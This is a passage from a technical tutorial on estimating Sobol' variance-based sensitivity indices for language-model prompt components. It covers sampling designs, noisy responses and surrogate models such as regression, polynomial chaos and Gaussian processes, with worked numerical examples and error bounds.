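Suppose $N = 1{,}000$ in the worked example, which makes 5,000 runs. The persona's two indices are both 0.04, but the design estimates the total index much more precisely. The standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, is about 0.002 for the total index and about 0.04 for the first-order index. The total-index estimate compares prompts that differ only in the persona, so every difference is either 0.10 or zero. The first-order estimate is the small difference between two much larger quantities, 0.0625 and 0.0600, each with its own sampling error, so it can be negative.

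Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation*, describe the same weakness in a closely related estimator. For first-order indices below about 0.1, they point to an alternative by the statistician Art Owen that needs four sets of inputs instead of two. A simpler option for prompt components is to compare average scores directly, since tables $A$ and $B$ together hold about 1,000 prompts with the persona and 1,000 without it. This needs no hybrids and lowers the standard error to about 0.01. *Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) also obtains all the first-order indices from one ordinary sample, by sorting the runs on each input. Levels of a prompt component usually have no order to sort by, but the analyst can group the runs by level instead. It therefore makes sense to use hybrids only for the total indices.

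### Comparison with the full grid

A full grid needs no estimation if the score is noiseless, meaning that the same prompt always gets the same score. The conditional averages and variances are then exact, and so is every interaction. Lauziere and colleagues used such a grid, with 8,192 prompts scored by token probability. With their eleven components and $N = 1{,}000$, the sampling design would have needed 13,000 runs and provided less information.

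| On/off components | Full grid | Sampling design, $N = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 12,000 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 15,000 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 16,000 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 22,000 |

The grid needs fewer runs than the sample for up to 13 components and more from 14 on, because each new on/off component doubles the grid but adds only $N$ runs to the sample. At 14 the two need almost the same number of runs, and the grid is still the better choice because its indices have no sampling error. By 20 the grid needs more runs than most budgets allow.

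The crossover depends on $N$, which the analyst chooses. With $N = 100$ it comes at 11 components. It also depends on the number of levels. Six components with ten levels each make a grid of a million prompts, while the sampling design still takes 8,000 runs with $N = 1{,}000$. If that is still too many, a surrogate can replace most of the runs (see "Estimating the indices through a surrogate").

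### Random masks and neural networks

Thomas Fel, Rémi Cadène and colleagues introduced total indices as a way to explain neural networks in their 2021 paper *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*. They divided an image into $11 \times 11$ cells and gave each cell a random mask value between 0 and 1, which faded its pixels towards a fixed baseline. The 121 mask values were the inputs, and the classifier's score for the class was the output. With $N = 32$, the two tables and 121 hybrids required $32 \times 123 = 3{,}936$ runs per image. They drew the masks from a low-discrepancy sequence, which covers the possible values more evenly than independent random draws.

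To test the explanations, they deleted the highest-ranked pixels first and tracked how fast the score fell. On 2,000 ImageNet images, their method did better on all four networks than the other methods that use only a model's outputs. For the ResNet50V2 network, it reached 0.121 (lower is better), against 0.127 for RISE, an earlier random-mask method that used 8,000 runs. With only 492 runs, their method reached 0.151, compared with 0.235 for deleting pixels at random. Thirty-two rows are far too few to estimate the indices precisely, but ranking regions requires less precision.

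The results on text were weaker. Fel and colleagues explained the decisions of two classifiers of film reviews, one based on the language model BERT and one on an older recurrent network. A mask value above 0.5 kept a word and a lower one removed it. To test the explanations, they deleted up to 20 words per sentence in order of importance. Total indices did better than the gradient-based methods, which use a network's internals, but removing one word at a time did better still. For BERT, removing one word at a time scored 0.531 and total indices scored 0.662, where lower is better. Giving each word's total index the sign of the change in output caused by removing that word alone improved the score to 0.598.

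Fel and colleagues blame the masks, which removed half of the words on average, often including those that supported the decision. When they lowered the threshold so that the masks removed far fewer words, BERT's score improved to 0.527. They used the same estimator and changed only the input distribution. The test also favours methods that stay close to the full text, because it starts with that text and deletes a few words.

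Later work moved from words to features inside the model. Jourdan (2024), in *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues*, uses Sobol' indices to rank the concepts in a text classifier's internal representation, and removes those that best predict a sensitive attribute such as gender. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, apply the Jansen formula to activations swapped between prompts. This raises a problem discussed in the section "Components that do not vary independently".

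### When the same prompt gets different scores

An image classifier normally gives the same image the same score every time. A language model usually draws its tokens at random, so two responses to an identical prompt can get different scores. Kouye and Mazo (2022), in *Regularizing nested Monte Carlo Sobol' index estimators*, write such a model as $Y = f(X, Z)$, where $Z$ is the random draw. Its variance has two parts:

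$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid X])}_{\text{between prompts}} + \underbrace{E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)]}_{\text{within a prompt}}.$$

The second part is the sampling noise. Call its share of the total $\nu$.

One argument for the Jansen estimator, repeated in *Estimation and model errors in Gaussian-process-based Sensitivity Analysis of functional outputs* (2025), is that it vanishes when the true total index is zero, but this does not hold when the scores are noisy. If component $i$ has no effect and each run uses a fresh random draw, the row of $A$ and its hybrid have the same expected score $m$. The observed scores are $m + e$ and $m + e'$, where $e$ and $e'$ are independent noise. Half of their expected squared difference is the within-prompt variance, and dividing this by $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ gives the component a total index of $\nu$.

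For a component with an effect, let $S_i$ and $ST_i$ be the indices of the prompt's mean score. The design then estimates

$$S_i^{\text{noisy}} = (1-\nu)\,S_i, \qquad ST_i^{\text{noisy}} = \nu + (1-\nu)\,ST_i.$$

The noise cancels from the numerator of the first-order estimator and remains only in the denominator, so the index shrinks. Kotlyarov and Prikhodko (2018) prove both relations in *Calibration of Sobol indices estimates in case of noisy output* for noise that shifts or rescales the score by amounts unrelated to the inputs. Both relations hold for indices of the mean score whatever form the noise takes, because the derivation uses only averages.

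Noise can easily be the largest term. Suppose the model in the worked example returns only text, and the analyst scores one response per prompt as right (1) or wrong (0). The scores 0.95, 0.85 and so on are then the probabilities of a right answer. The overall accuracy is 0.5, so the total variance is 0.25. Differences between prompts account for only 0.0625 of that, so the noise share is $\nu = 0.75$.

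| Component | $S_i$, from probabilities | $S_i$, one response each | $ST_i$, from probabilities | $ST_i$, one response each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| Document | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Persona | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| A component with no effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

The ranking stays the same, but the document's total index falls from twenty times the persona's to 1.25 times. The persona's indices are also misleading now. A first-order index of 0.01 and a total index of 0.76 would normally suggest strong interactions, but the persona has none.

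Running a full grid once causes the same problem in a milder form. The noise spreads evenly over all the terms of the functional ANOVA, and about half of those terms involve any given on/off component, so the useless component would get a total index of about half the noise share.

### Removing the noise, or reporting it

The most obvious remedy is to run each prompt $m$ times and average the scores, which divides the within-prompt variance by $m$. Ten responses per prompt reduce the noise share in the example from 0.75 to 0.23, and it takes 57 to reach 0.05. Kouye and Mazo show that if $m$ stays fixed as the analyst adds prompts, the first-order estimate converges to a value that is too low.

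Another remedy is to estimate the noise share and subtract it. Kotlyarov and Prikhodko add a dummy input that has no effect, which here means running every prompt of $A$ a second time. Its total index is an estimate of $\nu$, and solving the two relations above gives the corrected values:

$$S_i = \frac{S_i^{\text{noisy}}}{1-\nu}, \qquad ST_i = \frac{ST_i^{\text{noisy}} - \nu}{1-\nu}.$$

For the persona this is $(0.76 - 0.75)/0.25 = 0.04$, the correct value. The correction removes the bias but increases the variance, as Kotlyarov and Prikhodko also found in their tests. With $N = 1{,}000$ and one response per run, the persona's corrected total index has a standard error of about 0.16, four times the index itself.

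The standard error depends heavily on how the analyst allocates the runs. With 100 rows and ten responses to each prompt, it falls to about 0.05 even though there are slightly fewer runs in total, because averaging the responses reduces the noise before the estimator squares the differences. A full grid would lower it further, to about 0.01, by using the corrected design's 6,000 runs to cover each of the eight prompts 750 times. A noisy score is therefore another reason to choose the grid when there are few components.

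Repeated runs are a poor use of the budget when the goal is to estimate average accuracy rather than Sobol' indices. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated average accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU under several budgets. Asking each question three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as sampling more questions first and then more prompt wordings. Repeats matter less here because an average over questions doesn't square the noise, and new questions reduce a larger source of variance.

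Token probabilities avoid the noise from sampling responses when the model provides them and the answer is a single token, because the probability of the right answer is the average score over infinitely many responses. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends using them, along with repeated sampling. They work less well when the model writes out its reasoning first, because the probability of the final answer then depends on the reasoning the model happened to produce.

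The same paper advises against changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, just to reduce variance. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, which changes the function under study. Suppose the question in the worked example has two possible answers. At temperature zero the model is right whenever the probability of the right answer exceeds one half, so three of the eight prompts score 1 and the others score 0. The persona's total index rises from 0.04 to 0.27, the same as the instruction's, only because the persona lifts one prompt from 0.45 to 0.55. Temperature zero also may not remove the noise. Messing cites work in which the computing infrastructure alone produced standard deviations in accuracy of up to nine percentage points at that setting.

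Finally, the analyst can keep the noise and report it as another input. *Sensitivity Analysis in the Presence of Intrinsic Stochasticity* (2023) does this for simulations of fractured rock by treating the random seed as one more variable. The seed's total index is the noise share $\nu$. For single responses in the worked example, the analyst would report a noise share of 0.75 and total shares of 0.20 for the document, 0.08 for the instruction and 0.01 for the persona. Those three total shares are the noisy total indices minus $\nu$.

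Whether to leave the noise in the denominator depends on how the index will be used. *Global sensitivity analysis and Wasserstein spaces* (2020) describes one index for the random output itself, which includes the noise, and another for its average, which does not. The first suits a user who will see one response, for whom the document accounts for a fifth of the variation, while the second, 0.80 here, suits a developer comparing prompts by their average accuracy.

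### How large the noise is in creative tasks

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) measured the noise share by running every combination of model and prompt many times. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 versions of the prompt and 100 responses to each combination, or 12,000 responses in all. Besides the baseline, five versions used a prompting strategy, such as a creative persona or a worked example, and four made minor changes to the baseline, such as typing errors. An automated system rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the ideas in each response.

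| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt × model | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Within the same prompt and model | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The 10.8% is what remains after subtracting the other three shares. For the number of ideas, repeating the same prompt to the same model produced eight times as much variance as changing the prompt. Using fresh single responses without a correction would give a total index of 0.49 for the prompt, and more than two thirds of that would be noise. Removing the noise gives 0.23. For originality, the correction only lowers the total index from 0.59 to 0.54.

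The paper's confidence intervals are narrow, such as 35.8% to 37.1% for the prompt's share of the variance in originality. But Haase and colleagues computed them by resampling responses within each combination, so the intervals don't include the uncertainty from the choice of the ten prompts. Prompts with minor changes performed about as well as the baseline, and a set with fewer of them would probably have given the prompt a larger share. All the prompts concerned one object, and the shares could be quite different for code or mathematics. Haase and colleagues also acknowledge that the noise may include changes on the providers' servers.

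### Testing for an effect without computing a share

With a noisy model, it is sometimes enough to know whether a part of the prompt has any detectable effect. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) proposes a test for this called distribution-based sensitivity analysis, which needs only sampled responses and an embedding model. The test replaces one token of the prompt with a close neighbour in embedding space and collects a set of responses to each version. The similarities among responses to the original prompt show how much variation to expect from noise alone. The test compares these with the similarities between responses to the original prompt and responses to the altered one. It measures the difference using the energy distance, which compares the average similarity between the two sets with the averages within each. It also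 computes a p-value, then averages the results over several neighbours of the token.

In an example with a clinical prompt, none of the five largest word effects was statistically significant. Without p-values, those five words would have appeared to matter most. The rankings also differed greatly between models, with a rank correlation of only 0.14 between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Part of that disagreement could be noise, since the correlation fluctuated when there were few responses per prompt and settled only as the number grew.

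Unlike the Jansen estimator, this test doesn't give a useless token a large score just because the model is noisy. But it changes one token at a time around a single prompt, so it can miss interactions, just as the one-at-a-time test in the worked example missed the instruction. Its effect sizes also don't add up to a total. Rauba and colleagues list an ANOVA-style division of the variance as future work.

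## Estimating the indices through a surrogate

For twenty on/off components, the sampling design takes 22,000 runs, and each hybrid row helps estimate the total index of only one component. A surrogate, which is a model that approximates the language model and takes little compute, uses runs more efficiently because every scored prompt contributes to every index.

A surrogate can greatly reduce the number of model runs needed. Francom and Nachtsheim compared several methods on their ten-input model of material strength. A surrogate fitted to 1,000 runs gave the same first-order and total indices as a direct method with two million runs, and the direct method became more accurate than the surrogate only with tens of thousands of runs. But their model is a physical formula, and a language model's scores may vary much less regularly with the prompt.

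### The procedure

Panin (2019), in *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels*, sets out the method in general form. Applied to prompts, it has five steps:

1. Draw prompts from the input distribution.
2. Run the language model on them and compute the scores.
3. Fit the surrogate to most of the scores.
4. Predict the remaining scores and measure the error.
5. Compute the indices, either from a formula or by applying the estimators of the previous section to the surrogate, where a million runs cost next to nothing.

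*Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) follows the first three steps. It chooses the inputs and their distributions from medical knowledge, collects a language model's responses to a wide range of simulated scenarios, and fits a linear regression to them. It uses simple regressions because people can read the coefficients directly.

People often neglect the fourth step. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) studies "multiverse" analyses, in which researchers repeat a data analysis under every defensible combination of choices, such as which observations to exclude. The results form a grid, like the outputs from a full grid of prompts. Researchers often fit a model to such a grid to see which choices matter, but they seldom report how well it fits. Rewolinski and colleagues checked linear regressions on two well-known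 cases and found adjusted R² values of 0.816 and only 0.490.

### Regression

The simplest surrogate is an additive regression. If each on/off component is coded as +1 or −1 with equal probability, the surrogate is

$$\hat f = c_0 + c_1x_1 + \dots + c_kx_k.$$

Each $x_i$ has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with the others, so the surrogate's first-order index for component $i$ is $c_i^2$ divided by the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding $c_0^2$. The total index is the same number because the formula has no interaction terms, so the equality is an assumption rather than a finding.

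Adding products such as $x_1x_2$ lets the regression represent interactions. We then compute a component's total index by summing the squared coefficients of every term that contains it. The formula in the worked example is already a regression of this kind, so its squared coefficients gave the variance shares directly.

The squares work only with the right coding. With 1 for present and 0 for absent, which many regression programs use by default, the same eight scores give

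$$f = 0.25 + 0\,a + 0.20b + 0.10c + 0.40ab.$$

These coefficients measure changes from the bare question, so squaring them would repeat the mistake of the one-at-a-time test. The analyst can still fit the regression in this form, but should then either convert it or use its predictions to compute the averages over the grid.

The number of products is the main difficulty. Twenty components have 190 pairs, so a regression with all the pairs has 211 coefficients, and adding the triples makes 1,351. Lauziere and colleagues add a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, which sets those of less important components and interactions to exactly zero. The penalty also shrinks the coefficients that survive, so an analyst who wants variance shares should probably refit these without it. (The section "Indices and methods that report interactions" covers algorithms that search for a few important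 interactions in a long text.)

For right-or-wrong scores, Lauziere and colleagues use logistic regression, whose coefficients are on the log-odds scale, so the sum of squares gives indices of the log-odds. To get indices of accuracy, the analyst must first convert the predictions to probabilities and then decompose their variance.

Weighting the regression can also change what the coefficients mean. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) fits an additive regression that gives more weight to versions close to the original prompt, as the deletion methods for single responses do. This weighting effectively changes the input distribution, so the components generally no longer vary independently.

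### Polynomial chaos and its counterpart for on/off components

*Polynomial chaos* has nothing to do with chaos theory. It extends regression to numerical inputs, such as the number of examples in a prompt, by adding squares, cubes and higher powers. It combines the powers into polynomials $\psi_1, \psi_2, \dots$ that have mean 0 and variance 1 under the input distribution and are uncorrelated with each other. Products of these, one factor per component, form the terms of the surrogate:

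$$\hat f(x) = \sum_{\alpha} c_\alpha \Psi_\alpha(x), \qquad \Psi_\alpha(x) = \psi_{\alpha_1}(x_1)\,\psi_{\alpha_2}(x_2)\cdots\psi_{\alpha_k}(x_k).$$

The label $\alpha$ lists which polynomial each component contributes, with $\psi_0 = 1$ for a component that is not in the term. As before, the indices are sums of squares:

$$\hat S_i = \frac{\sum_{\text{only } \alpha_i > 0} c_\alpha^2}{\sum_{\alpha \neq 0} c_\alpha^2}, \qquad \widehat{ST}_i = \frac{\sum_{\alpha_i > 0} c_\alpha^2}{\sum_{\alpha \neq 0} c_\alpha^2}.$$

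Panin points out that the formulas also hold when the set of functions is finite, as it is for discrete inputs. An on/off component needs just one function besides the constant. With $x = 1$ for present, $x = 0$ for absent and a probability $p$ of being present, it is

$$\psi(x) = \frac{x - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

At $p = 1/2$ this is the familiar +1 and −1. At $p = 0.9$ it is 1/3 for present and −3 for absent. Rewriting the worked example with the document in 90% of the prompts gives

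$$f = 0.66 + 0.18a + 0.12\psi_b + 0.05c + 0.06a\psi_b.$$

The squares are 0.0324, 0.0144, 0.0025 and 0.0036. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.61, 0.27, 0.05 and 0.07, the same shares found earlier for this input distribution, without running the model again. Components with several unordered levels need more than one function each (see "Components with unordered alternatives").

Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos*, applied the method to a neural network that detects defects in photographs of weld seams. They randomly changed the brightness, rotation and tilt of one photograph 1,000 times and fitted polynomials of total degree up to four to the log-odds of the network's output. They used log-odds rather than probabilities because a polynomial can take values below 0 or above 1. With three inputs,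 a polynomial of degree four has only 35 coefficients.

Tilt alone explained 0.37 of the variance, brightness 0.171 and rotation 0.11. Interactions made up the remaining 0.349, of which 0.162 was between brightness and tilt. Adding all the terms that include tilt gives it a total index of 0.689, nearly twice its first-order index, a difference that an additive regression would not have shown.

Polynomial chaos includes the interactions allowed by the analyst's cut-off. For on/off components, the degree of a term is the number of components in it, so a cut-off at degree two gives a regression that includes every pair of components. A more flexible surrogate may predict slightly better, as a neural network did in *Interpretable epistemic uncertainty decomposition in sequential generative models via polynomial chaos surrogates* (2025), but it has no formula for the indices.

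### Gaussian processes

A *Gaussian process* assigns probabilities to functions instead of fitting a fixed list of terms. The analyst chooses a *kernel*, a formula for how strongly the scores of two prompts should correlate given how much the prompts differ. Conditioning on the observed scores then gives a prediction for every other prompt, with a standard deviation that is larger for prompts unlike those already run. If the scores are noisy, the analyst adds the noise variance to the model (Lambert, Helbert and Lauvernet, 2025, *Gradient-based Active Learning with Gaussian Processes for Global Sensitivity Analysis*).

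Gaussian processes allow interactions of every order, but the usual kernels expect them to be small. Take the common squared-exponential kernel with on/off components. Each component in which two prompts differ multiplies their correlation by a constant $\rho$, and this factor can be written with the ±1 coding as

$$\rho^{[x \neq x']} = \frac{1+\rho}{2} + \frac{1-\rho}{2}\,x\,x'.$$

Multiplying these factors over all the components gives the variance that the kernel assigns to each ANOVA term before seeing any data. Every component in the term contributes $(1-\rho)/2$ and every other component contributes $(1+\rho)/2$. If $\rho = 0.9$, an interaction of two components therefore gets 1/19 of the variance of a single component's effect, and an interaction of three gets 1/361. With twenty components, though, there are 190 pairs, which together get half as much variance as the twenty single effects.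 Enough data can override these prior variances, but with few prompts they strongly affect the estimates.

Francom and Nachtsheim expect Gaussian processes to do best when runs are scarce, at about 10 to 100 per input. For 100 to 1,000 runs per input, they recommend Bayesian versions of regression trees and splines.

### Tree ensembles

A regression tree splits the prompts by one component, then splits each group by another, and so on. It predicts each prompt's score as the average score of its final group. A random forest averages the predictions of many such trees, each fitted to a random resample of the data. Trees can capture interactions without anyone specifying them in advance, because a tree can split on the instruction among prompts that have the document and not among those that lack it.

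A random forest may still fail to capture interactions. Rewolinski and colleagues constructed a grid with three on/off decisions. The first two affect the result only through their interaction, and switching either one changes the result by 0.05. Switching the third changes it by 0.04, whatever the other two are. They fitted an additive regression and a random forest with default settings to the eight results.

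| | Decision 1 | Decision 2 | Decision 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True total index | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Coefficient in additive regression | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Total share in functional ANOVA of the forest | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Permutation importance in the forest | 0.00054 | 0.00053 | 0.00073 |

Every surrogate ranked the third decision highest. The regression could not represent the interaction. The forest could, but each tree was trained on a resample that omitted about a third of the eight results on average, and the trees predicted the omitted results badly.

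Eight data points are very few for fitting a forest, so the test is rather hard. A regression with every interaction would also have reproduced the grid exactly. Rewolinski and colleagues object that such a regression leaves no degrees of freedom for statistical inference. That rules out significance tests, but variance shares don't require them when the scores have no noise.

| Surrogate | Interactions it can represent | How to get the indices |
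|---|---|---|
| Additive regression | None | Squared coefficients |
| Regression with products | Those the analyst includes | Squared coefficients |
| Polynomial chaos | All up to the chosen degree | Squared coefficients |
| Gaussian process | All, usually expected to be small | Averages over a grid, or sampling |
| Tree ensemble | Those its splits find | Averages over a grid, or sampling |

### When the surrogate reproduces the whole grid

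*Permutation importance*, in the table of forest results above, is a popular way to rank inputs in machine learning. The analyst shuffles one column of the data and measures how much the surrogate's mean squared error increases. Functional-ANOVA importance applies the variance decomposition to the surrogate's predictions. Rewolinski and colleagues prove that the two measures are equal, up to a constant factor, when the surrogate reproduces every cell of a full grid.

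The proof is short. The error before shuffling is zero. After shuffling, each row still describes a cell of the grid, with a random level of component $i$ and everything else unchanged. The increase in error is therefore the average squared difference between two scores that differ only in component $i$, which is twice the conditional variance:

$$E[\text{permutation importance}_i] = 2\,E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_{\sim i})] = 2\,ST_i\,\mathrm{Var}(Y).$$

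The Jansen estimator uses the same reasoning, but with a hybrid table instead of shuffling. In the worked example, shuffling the document column leaves half of the rows unchanged on average. The others change by 0.60 or 0.20, depending on the instruction, so the expected increase is $\tfrac12 \times (0.36 + 0.04)/2 = 0.10$. Dividing by $2 \times 0.0625$ gives 0.80, the document's total index. The functional ANOVA case follows directly, because identical predictions have identical variance shares.

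Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that a surrogate for a complete grid is pointless, because it either gets the shares wrong or takes extra computation to reach numbers that can be calculated directly from the scores. Their framework, DECIDE, computes the importances from the grid. When it uses the mean and variance as its summaries, these importances are exactly the Sobol' indices.

The argument is convincing for noiseless scores. But with one noisy response per cell, a surrogate that matches every cell also matches the noise, and a simpler one can help by averaging the noise out. And most analysts who want a surrogate don't have a complete grid.

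### How far the indices can be wrong

Suppose, then, that the surrogate $\hat f$ is only approximately right. Call its error $\delta = f - \hat f$, and let RMSE be the root-mean-square of $\delta$ over the input distribution. The functional ANOVA consists of averages and subtractions, so the terms of $\delta$ are simply the terms of $f$ minus those of $\hat f$. Pick any group of terms, for instance all those that contain the persona, and write $f_A$, $\hat f_A$ and $\delta_A$ for their sums. The variances of the terms of $\delta$ add up to $\mathrm{Var}(\delta)$, so a group of them can't have more variance than the whole. In geometric language, picking out ANOVA terms is a projection, and a projection can't enlarge a function. Standard deviations obey the triangle inequality, so

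$$\left|\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(f_A)} - \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\hat f_A)}\right| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\delta_A)} \le \mathrm{RMSE}.$$

Panin turns this kind of argument into a bound on the indices themselves. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the RMSE divided by the standard deviation of the scores, which makes $R^2 = 1 - \mathcal{E}^2$. Then no first-order or total index is wrong by more than $\mathcal{E}$. For an estimate $\hat S$ close to 0 or 1 the limit is tighter:

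$$|S - \hat S| \le \mathcal{E} \cdot \min\left(1,\; \mathcal{E} + 2\sqrt{\hat S},\; \mathcal{E} + 2\sqrt{1-\hat S}\right).$$

The bound applies to any surrogate. *Sensitivity-Aware Surrogate Modeling with Random Feature Expansions* (2026) also proves a bound on the difference between true and surrogate indices for surrogates built from randomly chosen functions.

The square root makes these limits wider than one might expect from R². Suppose a surrogate of the worked example has an R² of 0.96, so that $\mathcal{E} = 0.2$, and gives the persona a total index of 0.04 and the document one of 0.80. The true total index could then be anywhere from 0 to 0.16 for the persona and from 0.60 to 1 for the document. A component with an estimated total index of zero has a true one of at most $\mathcal{E}^2 = 0.04$, and a component with an estimate above $\mathcal{E}^2$ must have some effect.

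Bahr and colleagues report a relative error of 0.057 for their weld-seam surrogate. If that error is $\mathcal{E}$, measured on fresh samples, tilt certainly has the largest effect on its own of the three inputs, but the true order of brightness (0.171) and rotation (0.11) could still be reversed.

In Panin's numerical tests, most of the bounds overstated the real errors, but the bounds can't be improved in general. Panin gives an example with two inputs whose true shares are 1/4 and 3/4. A surrogate with an $\mathcal{E}$ of 1/2, and so an R² of 0.75, swaps the two shares and ranks the inputs in the wrong order.

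### What an additive fit reveals about total indices

The *best* additive fit can't make that mistake. Suppose the components are independent and the surrogate has a free value for every level of every component. Interactions are then uncorrelated with any additive function, so the additive surrogate with the smallest mean squared error is exactly the additive part of the functional ANOVA, $f_0 + \sum_i f_i$. Its first-order variances are exact, and all the interactions end up in the error. Therefore $R^2 = \sum_i S_i$, and the interactions have a combined share of $1 - R^2$. Any given component takes part in somewhere between none and all of them:

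$$S_i \le ST_i \le S_i + (1 - R^2).$$

Suppose a prompt has three components, and the best additive fit has an R² of 0.75.

| Component | $S_i$ | Range for $ST_i$ | Total index of the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Instruction | 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Persona | 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.30 | 0.07 |

The last column divides by the variance of the surrogate's predictions instead of the variance of the scores. This makes the first-order shares a third too large, and the total indices look exact when they aren't. The persona could have a larger total index than the instruction. If the missing 0.25 is an interaction between the document and the persona, the total indices are 0.75 for the document, 0.20 for the instruction and 0.30 for the persona.

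At most one of the three components can be at the bottom of its range, because every interaction involves at least two of them. All three can be at the top if the missing variance comes entirely from the three-way interaction.

The worked example has an additive R² of 0.84. The total indices of the instruction (0.32) and the document (0.80) are at the top of their ranges, while that of the persona (0.04) is at the bottom. Before dropping a component based on an additive fit, the analyst should therefore check that the upper limit on its total index, $S_i + 1 - R^2$, is low.

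The same reasoning applies to the best fit that includes all pairs. A component's total index is at least the sum of its fitted shares and at most that sum plus $1 - R^2$, where $R^2$ is for the fit with pairs. The section "Variance shares measured in language models" covers how high $R^2$ gets for real prompts.

Ignoring sampling noise widens the range. Suppose R² is 0.75 on single responses and repeated runs show that noise accounts for 0.15 of the variance. That leaves only 0.10 for interactions. As a share of the variance in the mean score, this is $0.10/0.85 \approx 0.12$, and the first-order shares also need to be divided by 0.85.

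### Three sources of error

An index estimated through a surrogate can be wrong because the surrogate is too simple, was fitted to too few prompts, or was sampled too few times when estimating the index. *A sampling method based on highest density regions* (2025) separates the surrogate's error from the Monte Carlo error of sampling it, and notes that polynomial chaos has no Monte Carlo error because its indices are computed from the coefficients.

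Monte Carlo error is the easiest error to remove and the easiest to mistake for the whole uncertainty. Suppose an analyst fits an additive surrogate to the worked example and estimates the instruction's total index from a million pairs of surrogate runs. The estimate is 0.19, with a standard error well below 0.001, but the true value is 0.32. More runs would only narrow the interval around 0.19, because they all come from the same surrogate.

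To account for the error from having too few prompts, the analyst can resample the scored prompts, refit the surrogate each time and see how much the indices vary. This method, called the bootstrap, still doesn't account for the error from a surrogate that is too simple. In Panin's experiments, bootstrap intervals could be too wide for small samples and too narrow for large ones. As the sample grows, the refits of a surrogate that is too simple all converge to the same wrong function, so the interval can shrink toward zero width around a wrong index.

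Panin's risk bound covers both the surrogate and the sample of prompts. For a least-squares surrogate with $M$ terms, fitted to $n$ randomly drawn prompts with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error of any index is at most

$$\underbrace{1.2\,\frac{\text{best possible error}}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}}_{\text{too simple}} + \underbrace{\frac{4\sigma^2}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}\cdot\frac{M}{n} + 2n^{-r}}_{\text{too few prompts}}.$$

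The "best possible error" is the mean squared error that would remain with unlimited prompts. The term with $M/n$ comes from noise in the coefficients. The last term accounts for the chance that the random prompts are too unbalanced for a stable fit, and $r$ increases with the number of prompts per surrogate term. Adding terms to the surrogate lowers the first part of the bound and raises the rest.

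The bound is useful for understanding the trade-off but not for planning an experiment. A surrogate with ten on/off components and all their pairs has 56 terms, and the bound guarantees nothing with fewer than about 4,300 prompts, although the full grid has only 1,024. Panin gives a more extreme case, a polynomial surrogate with 125 terms that would need more than two million runs.

A surrogate can handle noise quite well. Suppose the worked example has seven more components with no effect, and the analyst scores one response to each of 1,000 prompts as right or wrong. The noise variance is 0.1875, so each coefficient has an error variance of about 0.00019. Ten of the terms involve any given component, so a component with no effect gets a total index of roughly $10 \times 0.00019/0.0625 \approx 0.03$, compared with 0.75 under the uncorrected sampling design.

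*Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (Do, Ajenifuja and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to compute the indices from a Gaussian process fitted to a limited number of scored prompts. The first uses only the mean prediction and gives one number per index, with no indication of its uncertainty. The second draws many functions compatible with the observed scores and computes the indices of each. The spread of the results shows how much the unscored prompts could change each index.

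With ten on/off components, the analyst can draw all 1,024 scores at once and compute each draw's indices exactly, without Monte Carlo error. With twenty, drawing all the scores together would require a covariance matrix with about a trillion entries. Do and colleagues describe methods that instead draw an approximate function, which the analyst can evaluate at any prompt.

Other Bayesian surrogates work similarly. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) describes computing the indices for each sample of a fitted surrogate's parameters. But *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) warns that using a Gaussian process doesn't by itself make a sensitivity analysis fully Bayesian. If the analyst fixes the surrogate's parameters at their best values, the indices depend on those values and leave out the uncertainty about them. A kernel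 whose prior favors small interactions can also give wrong indices with little stated uncertainty if a large interaction affects only prompts that nobody has run.

Choosing the prompts well can make up for a small number of runs. Lambert and colleagues fitted Gaussian processes to a test function with ten inputs, using designs of 50 to 500 runs, and computed the indices from the same Monte Carlo sample each time. Larger designs generally did better, but a few of the 50-run designs did about as well as much larger ones. This motivates *active learning*, which fits a surrogate, runs the model where a new score would be most informative, and repeats. Lambert and colleagues use the surrogate's derivatives to choose the next run, but derivatives aren't defined for components that are either on or off. A simpler rule for prompts is to choose the one that most reduces the overall uncertainty of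 the surrogate's predictions.

### Checking on held-out prompts

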